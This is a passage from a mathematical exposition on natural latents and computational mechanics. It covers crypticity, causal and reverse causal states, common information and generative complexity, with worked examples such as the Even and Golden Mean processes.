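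Without that assumption, Alice could always get her guarantee from a concept with no content, because a constant is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. The "if" half uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent and the mediation of Bob's, so a redundant concept is translatable even if it doesn't mediate. For example, the fact that a gas is hotter than 50 °C is translatable into any mediator Bob might use, but it doesn't make the two regions independent because it doesn't capture everything they share.

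The case for requiring redundancy depends on Bob being free to choose X₁ as his latent, and arguably nobody would. For the gas, it would mean explaining the connection between two regions by listing the position and velocity of every molecule in one of them. If we had reason to exclude such unwieldy latents, Alice might be able to guarantee a translation without redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this dependence when they say that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". The "if" half holds whichever mediator Bob chooses.

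With more than two parts, the "only if" half becomes weaker. X₁ doesn't generally make X₂ and X₃ independent of each other, so Bob may not be able to use it. He can always use all the parts but one, because that leaves only one part uncertain. The March 2025 version of the paper uses this choice, which shows only that Alice's latent must satisfy weak redundancy. The three coin flips above confirm that strong redundancy isn't necessary. Any mediator for (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) must determine B, because otherwise X₁ and X₂ would still share information about it, and the same is true of A and C. So if Alice's latent is the triple (A, B, C), it is a function of any mediator Bob might use, even though no single part determines it.

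A translation is guaranteed to exist, but the guarantee doesn't provide a method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell say that Alice and Bob would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The translation also doesn't have to work in both directions. Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks, and it is a function of hers only if it is also a redund.

The theorem still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy have small errors. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε_med and Alice's has redundancy error ε_red, Alice's latent has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty given Bob's. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the probabilities of the observed parts, and an approximate natural latent can stop being one after a very small change in those probabilities.

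### When a natural latent exists

Many collections of variables have no natural latent. For two parts, an exact natural latent must be a function of each, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell call such an equation a deterministic constraint between the parts. Mediation also requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the parts satisfy a deterministic constraint and are independent given its value.

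We can find the right constraint by listing the possible values of X₁ in one column and those of X₂ in another, and drawing a line between two values if they can occur together. The lines sort the values into separate clusters. Let U be the cluster that contains the values that actually occur. Either value alone determines U, so U is a redund. Any other redund must have the same value at both ends of every line, so it is constant within each cluster and is therefore a function of U. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) calls U the maximal common variable and notes that it exists for every pair and is unique up to relabelling.

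If a natural latent exists, it is the largest redund and must therefore be U. To see whether U is also a mediator, we can divide up the mutual information. Because each part determines U, the chain rule gives

I(X₁;X₂) = H(U) + I(X₁;X₂|U)

The last term is the mediation error of U. A natural latent therefore exists exactly when H(U) = I(X₁;X₂), meaning that all the information the parts share is contained in a value that can be determined from either part alone.

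Here is a case in which one exists. Each part has four possible values, and the entries are joint probabilities:

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The values of the two parts are either both in the low pair {1, 2} or both in the high pair {3, 4}. Either part alone determines which pair it is, and given the pair, the parts are independent. The natural latent is the choice between low and high, and its entropy of 1 bit equals the mutual information between the parts.

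If each equal pair of values within a block instead has probability 1/6 and each unequal pair 1/12, the largest redund is still whether the values are low or high. But the parts now share another 0.08 bits that this redund doesn't explain, so no exact natural latent exists any more.

The zeros in the table are essential too. If every combination of values is possible, all the values belong to one cluster and U is constant, so an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are mutually independent. Two neighbouring days in the wet/dry log have no exact natural latent because all four combinations of wet and dry can occur and the days share 0.53 bits of information. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about two flips of a coin with unknown bias, which have no good natural latent because one flip isn't enough to identify the bias.

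Information theorists had given names to both extremes long before natural latents. The entropy H(U) is the common information of Gács and Körner. Wyner's common information, which *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) defines alongside it, is the least information about the observations that any mediator W can contain, or the minimum of I(W;X₁,X₂). The mutual information lies between the two:

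H(U) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ Wyner's common information

According to an appendix to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), either quantity equals the mutual information exactly when X₁ and X₂ are independent given U. This is also the condition for a natural latent to exist. When there is no natural latent, the largest redund contains less information than the parts share, and every mediator contains more.

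The excess in a mediator has a direct interpretation. For an exact mediator M, the chain rule gives

I(M;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) = I(M;X₁|X₂) + I(M;X₂|X₁)

The right side is the total stochastic redundancy error of M. The gap between Wyner's common information and the mutual information is therefore the smallest such error an exact mediator can achieve. A lemma in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states this relationship for a gap of any size, although it was meant for analysing cryptography.

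The same work notes that Wyner's quantity changes continuously with the probabilities, while Gács and Körner's doesn't. For example, suppose we change the original table so that 1% of the time X₂ comes from the opposite pair to X₁. Every combination is now possible, so H(U) drops from 1 bit to 0, as it would for any smaller nonzero probability. The pair that X₁ belongs to is still an exact mediator, and X₂ leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is a good approximate natural latent even though an exact one no longer exists.

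Most of Wentworth and Lorell's examples from the physical world are approximate in this way. Temperatures estimated from two regions of a gas never match exactly, but they are extremely unlikely to differ by much. Wentworth and Lorell also expect that if part of a Markov chain's state almost never changes and the rest soon stops depending on its earlier values, the lasting part is an approximate natural latent between the chain's states at two distant times.

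## When a causal state is a natural latent of past and future

A cut at the present divides a process into two parts, so we can ask whether its past and future have a natural latent. The causal state S is the obvious candidate. It is a mediator between past and future, and the past determines it. To be a redund as well, it needs only one more property, which is that the future determines it too:

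H(S|future) = 0

The left side is the crypticity χ, so only crypticity can prevent the causal state from being a natural latent. In the wet/dry log, χ is 0.47 bits, the uncertainty about today's weather that remains when the whole future is known.

Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009), in *Time's Barbed Arrow*, took the name from cryptography. A cipher hides a message in a stream of symbols, and a process can likewise hide part of its state from anyone who sees only its output. In extreme cases E is close to zero while C_μ is large, so the output looks like coin tosses even though the best forecaster needs a great deal of memory. Their crypticity adds up the hidden information for both directions of time. The one-directional quantity χ = H(S|future) follows Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues (2011), in *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?*

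### The coincidence theorem

When χ is positive, the causal state is not a natural latent, and the following derivation shows that, if C_μ is finite, no other latent is either. Under this assumption, an exact natural latent of past and future exists if and only if χ = 0, and it is the causal state, up to a renaming of its values.

If χ = 0, the past and the future each determine S. Since S also mediates between them, it is a natural latent.

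For the other direction, suppose that Λ is a natural latent of past and future.

1. Λ is a redund, so it is a function of the past. It is also a mediator, so the rest of the past adds nothing to a forecast based on Λ. Λ is therefore a prescient state.
2. By the refinement lemma, every prescient state determines the causal state, so S = g(Λ) for some function g.
3. The future determines Λ, and Λ determines S. The future therefore determines S, and χ = 0.
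4. S is a mediator and Λ is a redund, so S also determines Λ. The two variables differ only in the names of their values.

Step 2 relies on the minimality of causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved this only in comparison with other functions of the past, but that is enough here because redundancy makes every natural latent a function of the past. Step 4 relies on Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines every redund.

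The wet/dry log therefore has no exact natural latent of past and future. Independent coin tosses have a trivial one. Their past and future are independent, so they have a single causal state and the natural latent is a constant.

Assuming C_μ is finite lets us write χ as C_μ − E. If C_μ is infinite, the four steps still work if we read "χ = 0" as "the future determines S". But a process with infinite C_μ and finite E cannot meet this condition, because if the future determined S, the past and future would share all of S's infinite entropy, and E would be infinite too. The barometer with two hidden states is such a process, so it has no exact natural latent of past and future. Its hidden state is a mediator with 1 bit of entropy, so E is at most 1 bit, while its forecaster needs infinitely many causal states with infinite entropy.

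When χ = 0, every mediator between past and future determines the causal state, even when the mediator is a generative model's hidden state and no observer could compute it from the past. Computational mechanics alone doesn't guarantee this. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, Alice can use the causal state as her latent and be sure that Bob's latent determines it.

### Running the process backwards

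We can also sort futures by what they imply about the past. Two futures belong to the same reverse causal state, written S⁻, when they give the same probability distribution over pasts. Everything proved about causal states holds with past and future exchanged. S⁻ is a function of the future and a mediator, and its crypticity is χ⁻ = H(S⁻|past).

James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017), in *Trimming the Independent Fat*, prove that we can replace the past by S and the future by S⁻ at the same time without losing any of the information they share. The four variables form a chain:

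past – S – S⁻ – future

Each variable in the chain depends on the more distant ones only through its neighbour. Once we know S⁻, the exact future therefore adds nothing about S, which gives

χ = H(S|S⁻), χ⁻ = H(S⁻|S) and E = I(S;S⁻)

The two crypticities are either both zero or both positive. If the future determines S, then two futures that determine the same value of S give the same distribution over pasts, because the past is independent of the future given S. Those futures belong to the same reverse causal state, so S⁻ is a function of S and χ⁻ = 0. The same argument works in the other direction. When both crypticities are zero, S and S⁻ are the same variable up to relabeling, and E equals the statistical complexity in both directions.

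*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* contains the equivalent result for any two variables with finitely many values. It merges the values of each variable that give the same distribution over the other, which is how we construct causal states. It then shows that if one merged variable determines the other, each determines the other, and that this happens exactly when a natural latent exists.

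*Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) describes some limiting cases of its Random Insertion Process as "semi-cryptic" and irreversible, which seems to conflict with this result. But when each reverse state determines the forward state, reverse states that determine the same forward state give the same distribution over pasts. The definition of reverse states requires us to merge them, and once they are merged, both crypticities are zero.

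Equal statistical complexity in both directions doesn't guarantee that the crypticity χ is zero. The wet/dry log has the same statistics backwards as forwards, yet its crypticity is 0.47 bits each way. A process can also have zero crypticity without looking the same in reverse. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats 1, 2, 3 forever. It runs 3, 2, 1 backwards, but it has the same three phases in both directions, and the past or the future alone identifies the current phase.

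When χ is positive, the information in S that the future lacks is about the past. S shares C_μ bits with the past, because it is a function of the past, while S⁻ shares only E bits with it. The forward causal state therefore carries χ more bits about the past than the reverse causal state does, even though we built the reverse state to reconstruct the past. Mahoney and colleagues' 2011 primer derives this difference and calls it "somewhat surprising".

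### A test on the arrows of the machine

We can tell whether χ is zero from a diagram of the ε-machine, without calculating any entropies. The diagram has a point for each causal state and an arrow for each possible move, labelled with the symbol that the process emits. Unifilarity means that no two arrows leaving the same state carry the same symbol. If no two arrows entering the same state carry the same symbol, the machine is also co-unifilar. In that case the next state and the symbol just emitted determine the previous state:

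H(S₀|X₁, S₁) = 0

Here S₀ is the present causal state, X₁ is the next symbol and S₁ is the next state. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* proves in an appendix that an ε-machine is co-unifilar exactly when χ = 0.

Suppose first that χ = 0. Given S₁, the symbols after X₁ are independent of everything earlier, so they add nothing about S₀ once X₁ and S₁ are known:

H(S₀|X₁, S₁) = H(S₀|S₁, X₁, X₂, …) ≤ H(S₀|X₁, X₂, …) = χ

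The left side must then be zero as well, which means that the machine is co-unifilar.

Now suppose that the machine is co-unifilar, and that an observer starts watching at the present, when the state is S₀. After L symbols, with L large, the observer is almost certain of the current state S_L. S_L and the last symbol determine S_{L−1}, and repeating this step backwards through the symbols gives S₀. The observer's uncertainty about S₀ is therefore no greater than their uncertainty about S_L, which tends to zero as L grows, provided C_μ is finite. So χ = 0.

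A machine fails the test when two states emit the same symbol and move to the same next state. The process then behaves the same whichever state it came from, so later symbols can't reveal which one it was. Before the merger, the difference between the two states mattered for prediction. The 2011 primer describes crypticity as information needed for prediction now that the machine must erase later.

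### The Even Process and the Golden Mean Process

Two small machines show why this test matters. Each has two states, A and B, and generates a sequence of 0s and 1s.

In the Even Process, state A either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. State B always emits 1 and returns to A, so every unbroken run of 1s between two 0s has even length.

The Golden Mean Process has the same states and moves but swaps the two symbols that A can emit. State A emits 1 and stays in A with probability 1/2, or emits 0 and moves to B with probability 1/2. State B always emits 1 and returns to A, so the process never produces two 0s in a row.

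Because the moves are the same, so are the long-run probabilities. The process enters B only from A, and does so half the time it is in A, so B is half as common as A. The probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, which gives both processes

C_μ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits

The processes also have the same entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the whole past. State A leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and state B leaves none, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 of a bit per symbol.

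In the Even Process, the arrow from A to itself carries the symbol 0, the arrow from B to A carries 1, and only one arrow enters B. The machine is therefore co-unifilar, so χ = 0 and E = C_μ = 0.918 bits. In the Golden Mean Process, both arrows into A carry 1, so χ is positive.

We can confirm the result for the Even Process by looking at a run of 1s that crosses the present. If the past ends in 0, 1, 1, 1, the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd, so the process must be in state B, halfway through a pair. The whole run has even length, so the number of 1s before the next 0 must also be odd. The past alone or the future alone therefore reveals whether the present splits a pair, which is the natural latent. The present splits a pair with probability 1/3, so the latent's entropy is 0.918 bits.

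*Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) explains the result in terms of the first 0 to appear, which settles the position of every 1 before it. A short stretch of the future may not include that 0. The first ten symbols are all 1s with probability 1/32, and such a run is equally likely from A and from B, so it leaves the original 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the state. Averaged over all futures, ten symbols leave 0.918/32 = 0.029 bits. The full future determines the state exactly only because an endless run of 1s has probability zero.

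In the Golden Mean Process, the last symbol determines the causal state. A past ending in 1 leads to state A, and a past ending in 0 leads to state B. Three combinations of the last symbol and the next can occur, each with probability 1/3: 1 then 1, 1 then 0, and 0 then 1. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1, and the state is certainly A. If the next symbol is 1, the two states are equally likely. Later symbols don't help, because the process is in A after that 1 whichever state it came from. The next symbol is 1 two-thirds of the time, and in that case 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so

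χ = 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits and E = 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits

The Golden Mean Process therefore has no exact natural latent of past and future, although its machine has the same statistical complexity and entropy rate as the Even Process's machine. Ellison and colleagues give the Golden Mean Process's crypticity as 1.33 bits because they add the two directions of time, each of which contributes 0.667 bits.

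The result doesn't depend on the fair coin in state A. Let p be the probability that the process stays in A, and let H(p) be the entropy of an event with probability p. The Even Process has χ = 0 for every p, while Ellison and colleagues find that the Golden Mean Process has χ = H(p)/(2 − p), which is positive for 0 < p < 1. At p = 0 the Golden Mean Process strictly alternates between 0 and 1, and its crypticity is zero.

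### Cryptic order

*Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) classifies processes by their cryptic order. This is the smallest k for which the symbols from the present onwards, alone, always determine S_k, the causal state k steps from now. The cryptic order is 0 exactly when χ = 0.

The cryptic order resembles the Markov order, the number of recent symbols needed to determine the current state, except that the symbols after S_k can also be used to identify it. The cryptic order can therefore never exceed the Markov order.

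Markov order and cryptic order rank our examples in opposite ways. The Golden Mean Process has Markov order 1, because the last symbol determines the state, and its cryptic order is also 1. The Even Process has infinite Markov order, because a run of 1s can be longer than any fixed window, but its cryptic order is 0. The Golden Mean Process is easier to forecast from a fixed window, but only the Even Process has a natural latent of past and future.

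For any number of steps k, Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield split the crypticity into two terms:

χ = H(S₀|X₁, …, X_k, S_k) + H(S_k|X₁, X₂, …)

The first term is the information that mergers erase within k steps, and the second is the information still hidden after k steps. The second term reaches zero when k reaches the cryptic order.

With k = 1, the first term is the quantity in the co-unifilarity test. It is zero exactly when χ is zero, but it can underestimate χ when χ is positive. For example, suppose that at least two 1s must follow every 0, and that after those two 1s the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This process has three causal states and a cryptic order of 2. Its crypticity is 1 bit, but one step of merging accounts for only half a bit.

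More generally, if at least k 1s must follow every 0, the cryptic order is k and χ = 2k/(k + 2). As k increases, the order grows without limit, but χ stays below 2 bits. The cryptic order therefore measures how far ahead some state remains ambiguous, not how much information is hidden.

The Nemo Process has only three states but infinite cryptic order. State A emits 1 and stays in A, or emits 0 and moves to B. State B always emits 0 and moves to C. State C returns to A, emitting either 1 or 0. A 1 always leads to A, but it may have come from A or C, and the 0s before it only move the process around the cycle. However many 0s come first, the observer can't tell which of two states the process started in. If both random choices are fair, one of those states is always twice as likely as the other, so every future leaves 0.918 of the original 1.5 bits of uncertainty.

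### Common information

Common information provides another test. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest redund, and Wyner common information is the least information about the parts that a mediator can contain. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, illustrate common information with two sets of pictures, one of aeroplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. Intuitively, the sky is what the two sets have in common.

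When the parts are the past and the future, the causal state adds an upper limit to the inequalities for these measures:

Gács–Körner ≤ E ≤ Wyner ≤ C_μ

The last inequality holds because S is a mediator and contains C_μ bits about the past. If χ = 0, then E = C_μ and S is also the largest redund, so all four quantities are equal. Conversely, if the Gács–Körner common information equals E, the largest redund is a mediator, so a natural latent exists and χ = 0.

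Infinite pasts and futures would make these quantities hard to calculate, but we can replace the past with S and the future with S⁻. The largest redund stays the same because any redund of past and future is a function of every mediator, including both S and S⁻. Wyner's quantity also stays the same. Given S and S⁻, the past depends only on S and the future only on S⁻, so a mediator between S and S⁻ constructed from those two variables alone also mediates between past and future. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield conjecture that such substitutions preserve both kinds of common information for any number of variables, but the argument here is enough for two.

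A process can have infinitely many causal states in one direction of time and finitely many in the other, as Jurgens and Crutchfield note. When both sets are finite, we can apply the test to an ordinary table of probabilities. The condition χ = 0 is then also equivalent to E being equal to Wyner's common information.

For the Even Process, the table has only two possible entries. The runs on the two sides of the cut are either both even, with probability 2/3, or both odd, with probability 1/3. Each entry forms its own cluster, and either side alone determines which one occurred. The Gács–Körner common information is therefore 0.918 bits, equal to E.

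For the Golden Mean Process, S corresponds to the last symbol and S⁻ to the next. A last symbol of 1 can precede either 0 or 1, and a next symbol of 1 can follow either, so the three possible combinations connect all the values into one cluster, and the largest redund is a constant. Past and future share 0.252 bits, but no non-trivial fact can be determined from the past alone and also from the future alone.

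We can also work out Wyner's common information for the Golden Mean Process. Two 0s never meet at the cut, so each value of a mediator must guarantee that the last symbol is 1 or that the next symbol is 1, because otherwise conditional independence would give two 0s a positive probability. We can therefore merge the mediator's values into two, "the last symbol is 1" and "the next symbol is 1", without adding any information. The only choice left is how to label the cuts where both symbols are 1.

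If all those cuts get the same label, the mediator is either the causal state or the reverse causal state, each of which contains 0.918 bits. Choosing the label by a fair coin toss reduces this. Under either label, one of the two symbols is certain to be 1 and the other is 1 with probability 1/3, which leaves 0.918 of the original log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The mediator therefore contains 1.585 − 0.918 = 0.667 bits about the past and future, and by symmetry no other split gives less. Its entropy is 1 bit because it includes the coin toss.

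| | Even Process | Golden Mean Process |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical complexity C_μ (bits) | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Gács–Körner common information (bits) | 0.918 | 0 |
| Excess entropy E (bits) | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Wyner's common information (bits) | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| Crypticity χ (bits) | 0 | 0.667 |
| Cryptic order | 0 | 1 |
| Markov order | infinite | 1 |

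### How often crypticity vanishes

Every periodic process, like the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, has χ = 0, because its machine is a single loop with only one arrow entering each state. For period n, C_μ and E both equal log₂ n.

A noisy process can also have zero crypticity. Suppose a process alternates between the symbol pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a coin toss picks the symbol from the pair each time. Each symbol adds a new random bit, but the phase is still a natural latent. The weather station placed at random at one of two sites also passes the test, because there are no transitions between its two causal states.

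Ordinary Markov chains usually fail. Suppose that the last symbol determines the forecast and that every symbol gives a different forecast. The causal state is then the last symbol X₀, and its crypticity is

χ = H(X₀|X₁) = H(X₁|X₀)

The two conditional entropies are equal because X₀ and X₁ have the same entropy in a stationary process. The right side is the entropy rate, so crypticity is zero only if each symbol determines the next. In the wet/dry log, the entropy rate and the crypticity are both 0.47 bits. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* gives the more general form χ = R × entropy rate, for processes of Markov order R whose causal states correspond one to one with blocks of R symbols.

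*The Many Roads to Synchrony* (James, Mahoney and colleagues, 2010) surveyed ε-machines exhaustively and found that infinite Markov order and infinite cryptic order are dominant among processes with finite memory. Any process with infinite cryptic order has positive crypticity. The survey doesn't show how common such processes are in nature or how large their crypticities are. *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (Onggadinata, Tanggara and colleagues, 2024) likewise remarks that an ε-machine is "rarely" co-unifilar, a property the paper calls reversibility.

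A rough count suggests why. Suppose each state of a six-state machine can emit either of two symbols, and we choose at random where each arrow leads. The machine is co-unifilar only if the six arrows for each symbol lead to six different states. For one symbol, this happens in 720 of 46,656 cases, or about 1.5%. For both symbols, the chance is about 1 in 4,200. Machines with fewer arrows have fewer chances for two arrows with the same symbol to lead to the same state, which is how the Even Process avoids this.

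The cryptic order depends only on the arrows, not on their probabilities. James, Mahoney and colleagues illustrated this by assigning several dozen random sets of probabilities to a four-state machine, whose cryptic order was 2 each time. Changing the probabilities of the arrows in the Even Process therefore can't destroy its natural latent, as long as every arrow keeps a nonzero probability.

Adding an arrow can make the machine stop being co-unifilar. Suppose that state B, which previously always completed a pair of 1s, now emits 0 and returns to A 1% of the time. Both A and B can then move to A with the symbol 0, so the machine is no longer co-unifilar. The run of 1s ahead still usually shows whether the cut splits a pair, but no longer with certainty. The crypticity rises from 0 to 0.10 bits, and the Gács–Körner common information falls from 0.918 bits to zero.

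## Minimal among predictors, or minimal among all mediators

In the Golden Mean Process, the causal state is the last symbol and the reverse causal state is the next one. Both mediate between past and future and have an entropy of 0.918 bits, the minimum for any mediator. As the calculation of Wyner's common information showed, we can merge any mediator's values into two groups, those that guarantee the last symbol is 1 and those that guarantee the next symbol is 1. Each group has a probability of at least 1/3, so the merged variable has at least 0.918 bits of entropy, and the original mediator has at least as much because merging values can't increase entropy. But knowing one of the two causal states still leaves 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the other.

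So a mediator can have the lowest possible entropy without being a function of every other mediator. A natural latent has both properties, but a causal state is guaranteed to have them only when compared with summaries of the past.

### Four parts of a model's state

Let R be any mediator between past and future. It may be a causal state, the hidden state of a generative model or a variable read off the future. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* splits its entropy into four parts:

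H(R) = E + χ(R) + ζ(R) + φ(R)

- The crypticity χ(R) = I(R; past | future) is information that R shares with the past but not with the future.
- The oracular information ζ(R) = I(R; future | past) is information that R shares with the future but not with the past.
- The gauge information φ(R) = H(R | past, future) is information that R shares with neither. The name comes from gauge freedom in physics, where a choice of description has no observable effect.

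To derive the formula, we expand the information that the past and R together carry about the future in two ways:

I(R; future) + I(past; future | R) = I(past; future) + I(R; future | past)

Mediation makes the second term on the left zero, so I(R; future) = E + ζ(R). The rest of R's entropy is χ(R), which R shares only with the past, plus φ(R), which it shares with neither the past nor the future.

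R has ζ(R) + φ(R) bits of uncertainty given the past, and χ(R) + φ(R) given the future. A causal state is a function of the past, so its oracular information ζ and gauge information φ are zero. A reverse causal state is a function of the future, so its crypticity χ and gauge information are zero. An exact natural latent is determined by either the past or the future alone, so all three terms are zero and its entropy is exactly E. A generative state can have nonzero values for all three.

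The table gives the split in bits for several mediators. The coin-toss mediator is the one that attained Wyner's common information, and the non-unifilar model comes from *Synchronization and Control*.

| Process and mediator | E | χ(R) | ζ(R) | φ(R) | H(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Process, causal state (a natural latent) | 0.918 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| Golden Mean, causal state | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
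| Golden Mean, reverse causal state | 0.252 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.918 |
| Golden Mean, coin-toss mediator | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Golden Mean, non-unifilar model | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 1.918 |

The non-unifilar model has one bit of gauge information because it joins two copies of the same machine, and nothing in the output shows which copy is running.

### Only oracular information can beat the causal state

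Suppose that a mediator R has no oracular information. Two equations then hold:

P(future | past, R) = P(future | R), by mediation

P(future | past, R) = P(future | past), because ζ(R) = 0

R therefore gives the same forecast as the whole past. The causal state S is defined by that forecast, so R determines S, and H(R) ≥ C_μ.

This argument still works if R depends on private coin tosses as well as the past. Löhr's 2010 thesis, *Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures*, proves this extension of Shalizi and Crutchfield's minimality theorem. It also proves that, for a countable alphabet, no unifilar generative model can have lower state entropy than the causal states.

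Causal states are thus minimal among all mediators with no oracular information. By the same argument with time reversed, reverse causal states are minimal among all mediators with no crypticity. A natural latent is minimal among all mediators, without either restriction.

### Generators smaller than the causal state

The generative complexity C_g of a process is the smallest state entropy of any hidden Markov model that generates it. Löhr gives the ordering

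E ≤ C_g ≤ C_μ

The left inequality follows from the four-way split, since none of the other three terms can be negative. The right inequality holds because the ε-machine is a hidden Markov model that generates the process. In words, as *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) puts it, the information that can be predicted is at most the information needed to produce the future, which is at most the information needed to predict it.

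The perturbed coin shows how a generator can use less memory than a forecaster. Its causal state has 1 bit of entropy for every turning probability r except 1/2. When r is below 1/2, each step is equivalent to keeping the coin's last side with probability 1 − 2r and replacing it with the result of a fair toss with probability 2r. Half of those tosses change the side, so the coin turns with probability r.

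Löhr's three-state model, as Ruebeck and colleagues describe it, makes this choice one step ahead. Its states amount to "heads comes next", "tails comes next" and "a fair toss comes next", with probabilities 1/2 − r, 1/2 − r and 2r. Near r = 1/2 the model is almost always in the fair-toss state, so its entropy is low even though it has more states than the ε-machine. The entropy is below 1 bit for r between about 0.386 and 0.5.

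Ruebeck and colleagues found that two states are enough to do better. For the wet/dry log, where r = 0.1, one of their minimal generators works as follows:

- In state A, the next day is certain to be wet.
- In state B, the next day is dry with probability 0.9.
- After a dry day, the generator moves to B. After a wet day, it moves to A with probability 8/9 and to B with probability 1/9.

The chance that a wet day follows a wet day is then 8/9 + 1/9 × 0.1 = 0.9, as it should be. State A has probability 4/9, so the state entropy is 0.991 bits. For any r below 1/2, their formulas give C_g = H(1/(2 − 2r)), where H is the entropy of a single event with the given probability.

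| r | E | C_g | Löhr's model | C_μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.52 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1 |

The gap between predicting and generating, C_μ − C_g, is largest when the process is almost random, and it approaches 1 bit as r approaches 1/2. The gap between C_g and E is largest near r = 0.3, at about 0.74 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues similarly find that, across all two-symbol Markov chains, the two gaps are large for different processes.

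At r = 0.1, the generator's 0.991 bits consist of 0.531 bits of E, 0.208 each of crypticity and oracular information, and 0.043 of gauge information. At r = 0.45, gauge information accounts for 0.25 of the generator's 0.44 bits, although Ruebeck and colleagues describe it as generally a small part of C_g.

Swapping "wet" and "dry" in the generator gives a second generator with the same entropy, and neither generator's state determines the other's. So, unlike the causal states, the smallest generator is not always unique.

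Onggadinata and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to find C_g, and that C_g is strictly greater than E in the cases where it is known. The four-way split explains the strict inequality. If a model's state had entropy E, the other three terms would be zero, so the state would be a natural latent and, by the coincidence theorem, the causal state. Löhr proves that a smallest model exists whenever C_g is finite, so for finite E, C_g = E exactly when the process has a natural latent. Löhr also shows directly that C_g > E whenever C_g < C_μ.

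C_μ can exceed C_g by an arbitrarily large amount. In one of Löhr's examples, a generator has two states. From the first, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and moves to the second, with equal probability. From the second, it always emits 1, and it returns to the first with a small probability, say 0.01. The generator is in its second state 98% of the time, so its state entropy is only 0.14 bits. A forecaster must track how many 1s have appeared since the last 0, because each count leads to a slightly different forecast, and this takes at least 6.67 bits.

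Most of that memory has little practical value. After two 1s, the chance that the generator is in its second state is 99%, and after three it is 99.005%. Further 1s change it even less.

### A predictor and a retrodictor

Reverse causal states are mediators that aren't computed from the past. Suppose Alice predicts a process's future from its past, while Bob retrodicts its past from its future. Each keeps the smallest summary that does the job perfectly. Alice's summary is the causal state S, and Bob's is the reverse causal state S⁻.

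Crutchfield and colleagues use the Random Insertion Process to show that the two summaries can differ in size. The process emits one block of symbols after another. When both of its parameters are 1/2, half of the blocks are 1, 1. The rest are 0, then an inserted random bit, then 1, so every block ends in 1.

Alice needs to know only the position within the block, which has three possible values, while Bob's state has four. The table gives their joint probabilities and describes each of Bob's states by what comes next.

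| Alice's state | Closing 1 | A 1, then a closing 1 | Inserted 0 | Opening 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a block | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| After an opening 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Before a closing 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice's states have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so C_μ is 1.522 bits forward. Bob's have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives 1.846 bits backward. The entropy of the pair is 2.122 bits. Ellison and colleagues prove that E is the mutual information between the two states, so

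E = 1.522 + 1.846 − 2.122 = 1.246 bits

The table shows that whenever Alice knows a closing 1 comes next, Bob does too. In her other two states, which together have probability 0.6, Bob is equally likely to be in either of two states, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Her state therefore leaves an average of 0.6 × 1 = 0.600 bits of uncertainty about his.

Three of Bob's states determine Alice's, but "a 1, then a closing 1", which has probability 0.3, does not. Those symbols may be a whole block or the end of a longer one, and what follows is the same either way. When Bob is in that state, Alice is at the start of a block with probability 2/3 and after an opening 0 with probability 1/3, so the uncertainty about her state is 0.918 bits. On average, Bob's state leaves 0.3 × 0.918 = 0.275 bits unknown about Alice's.

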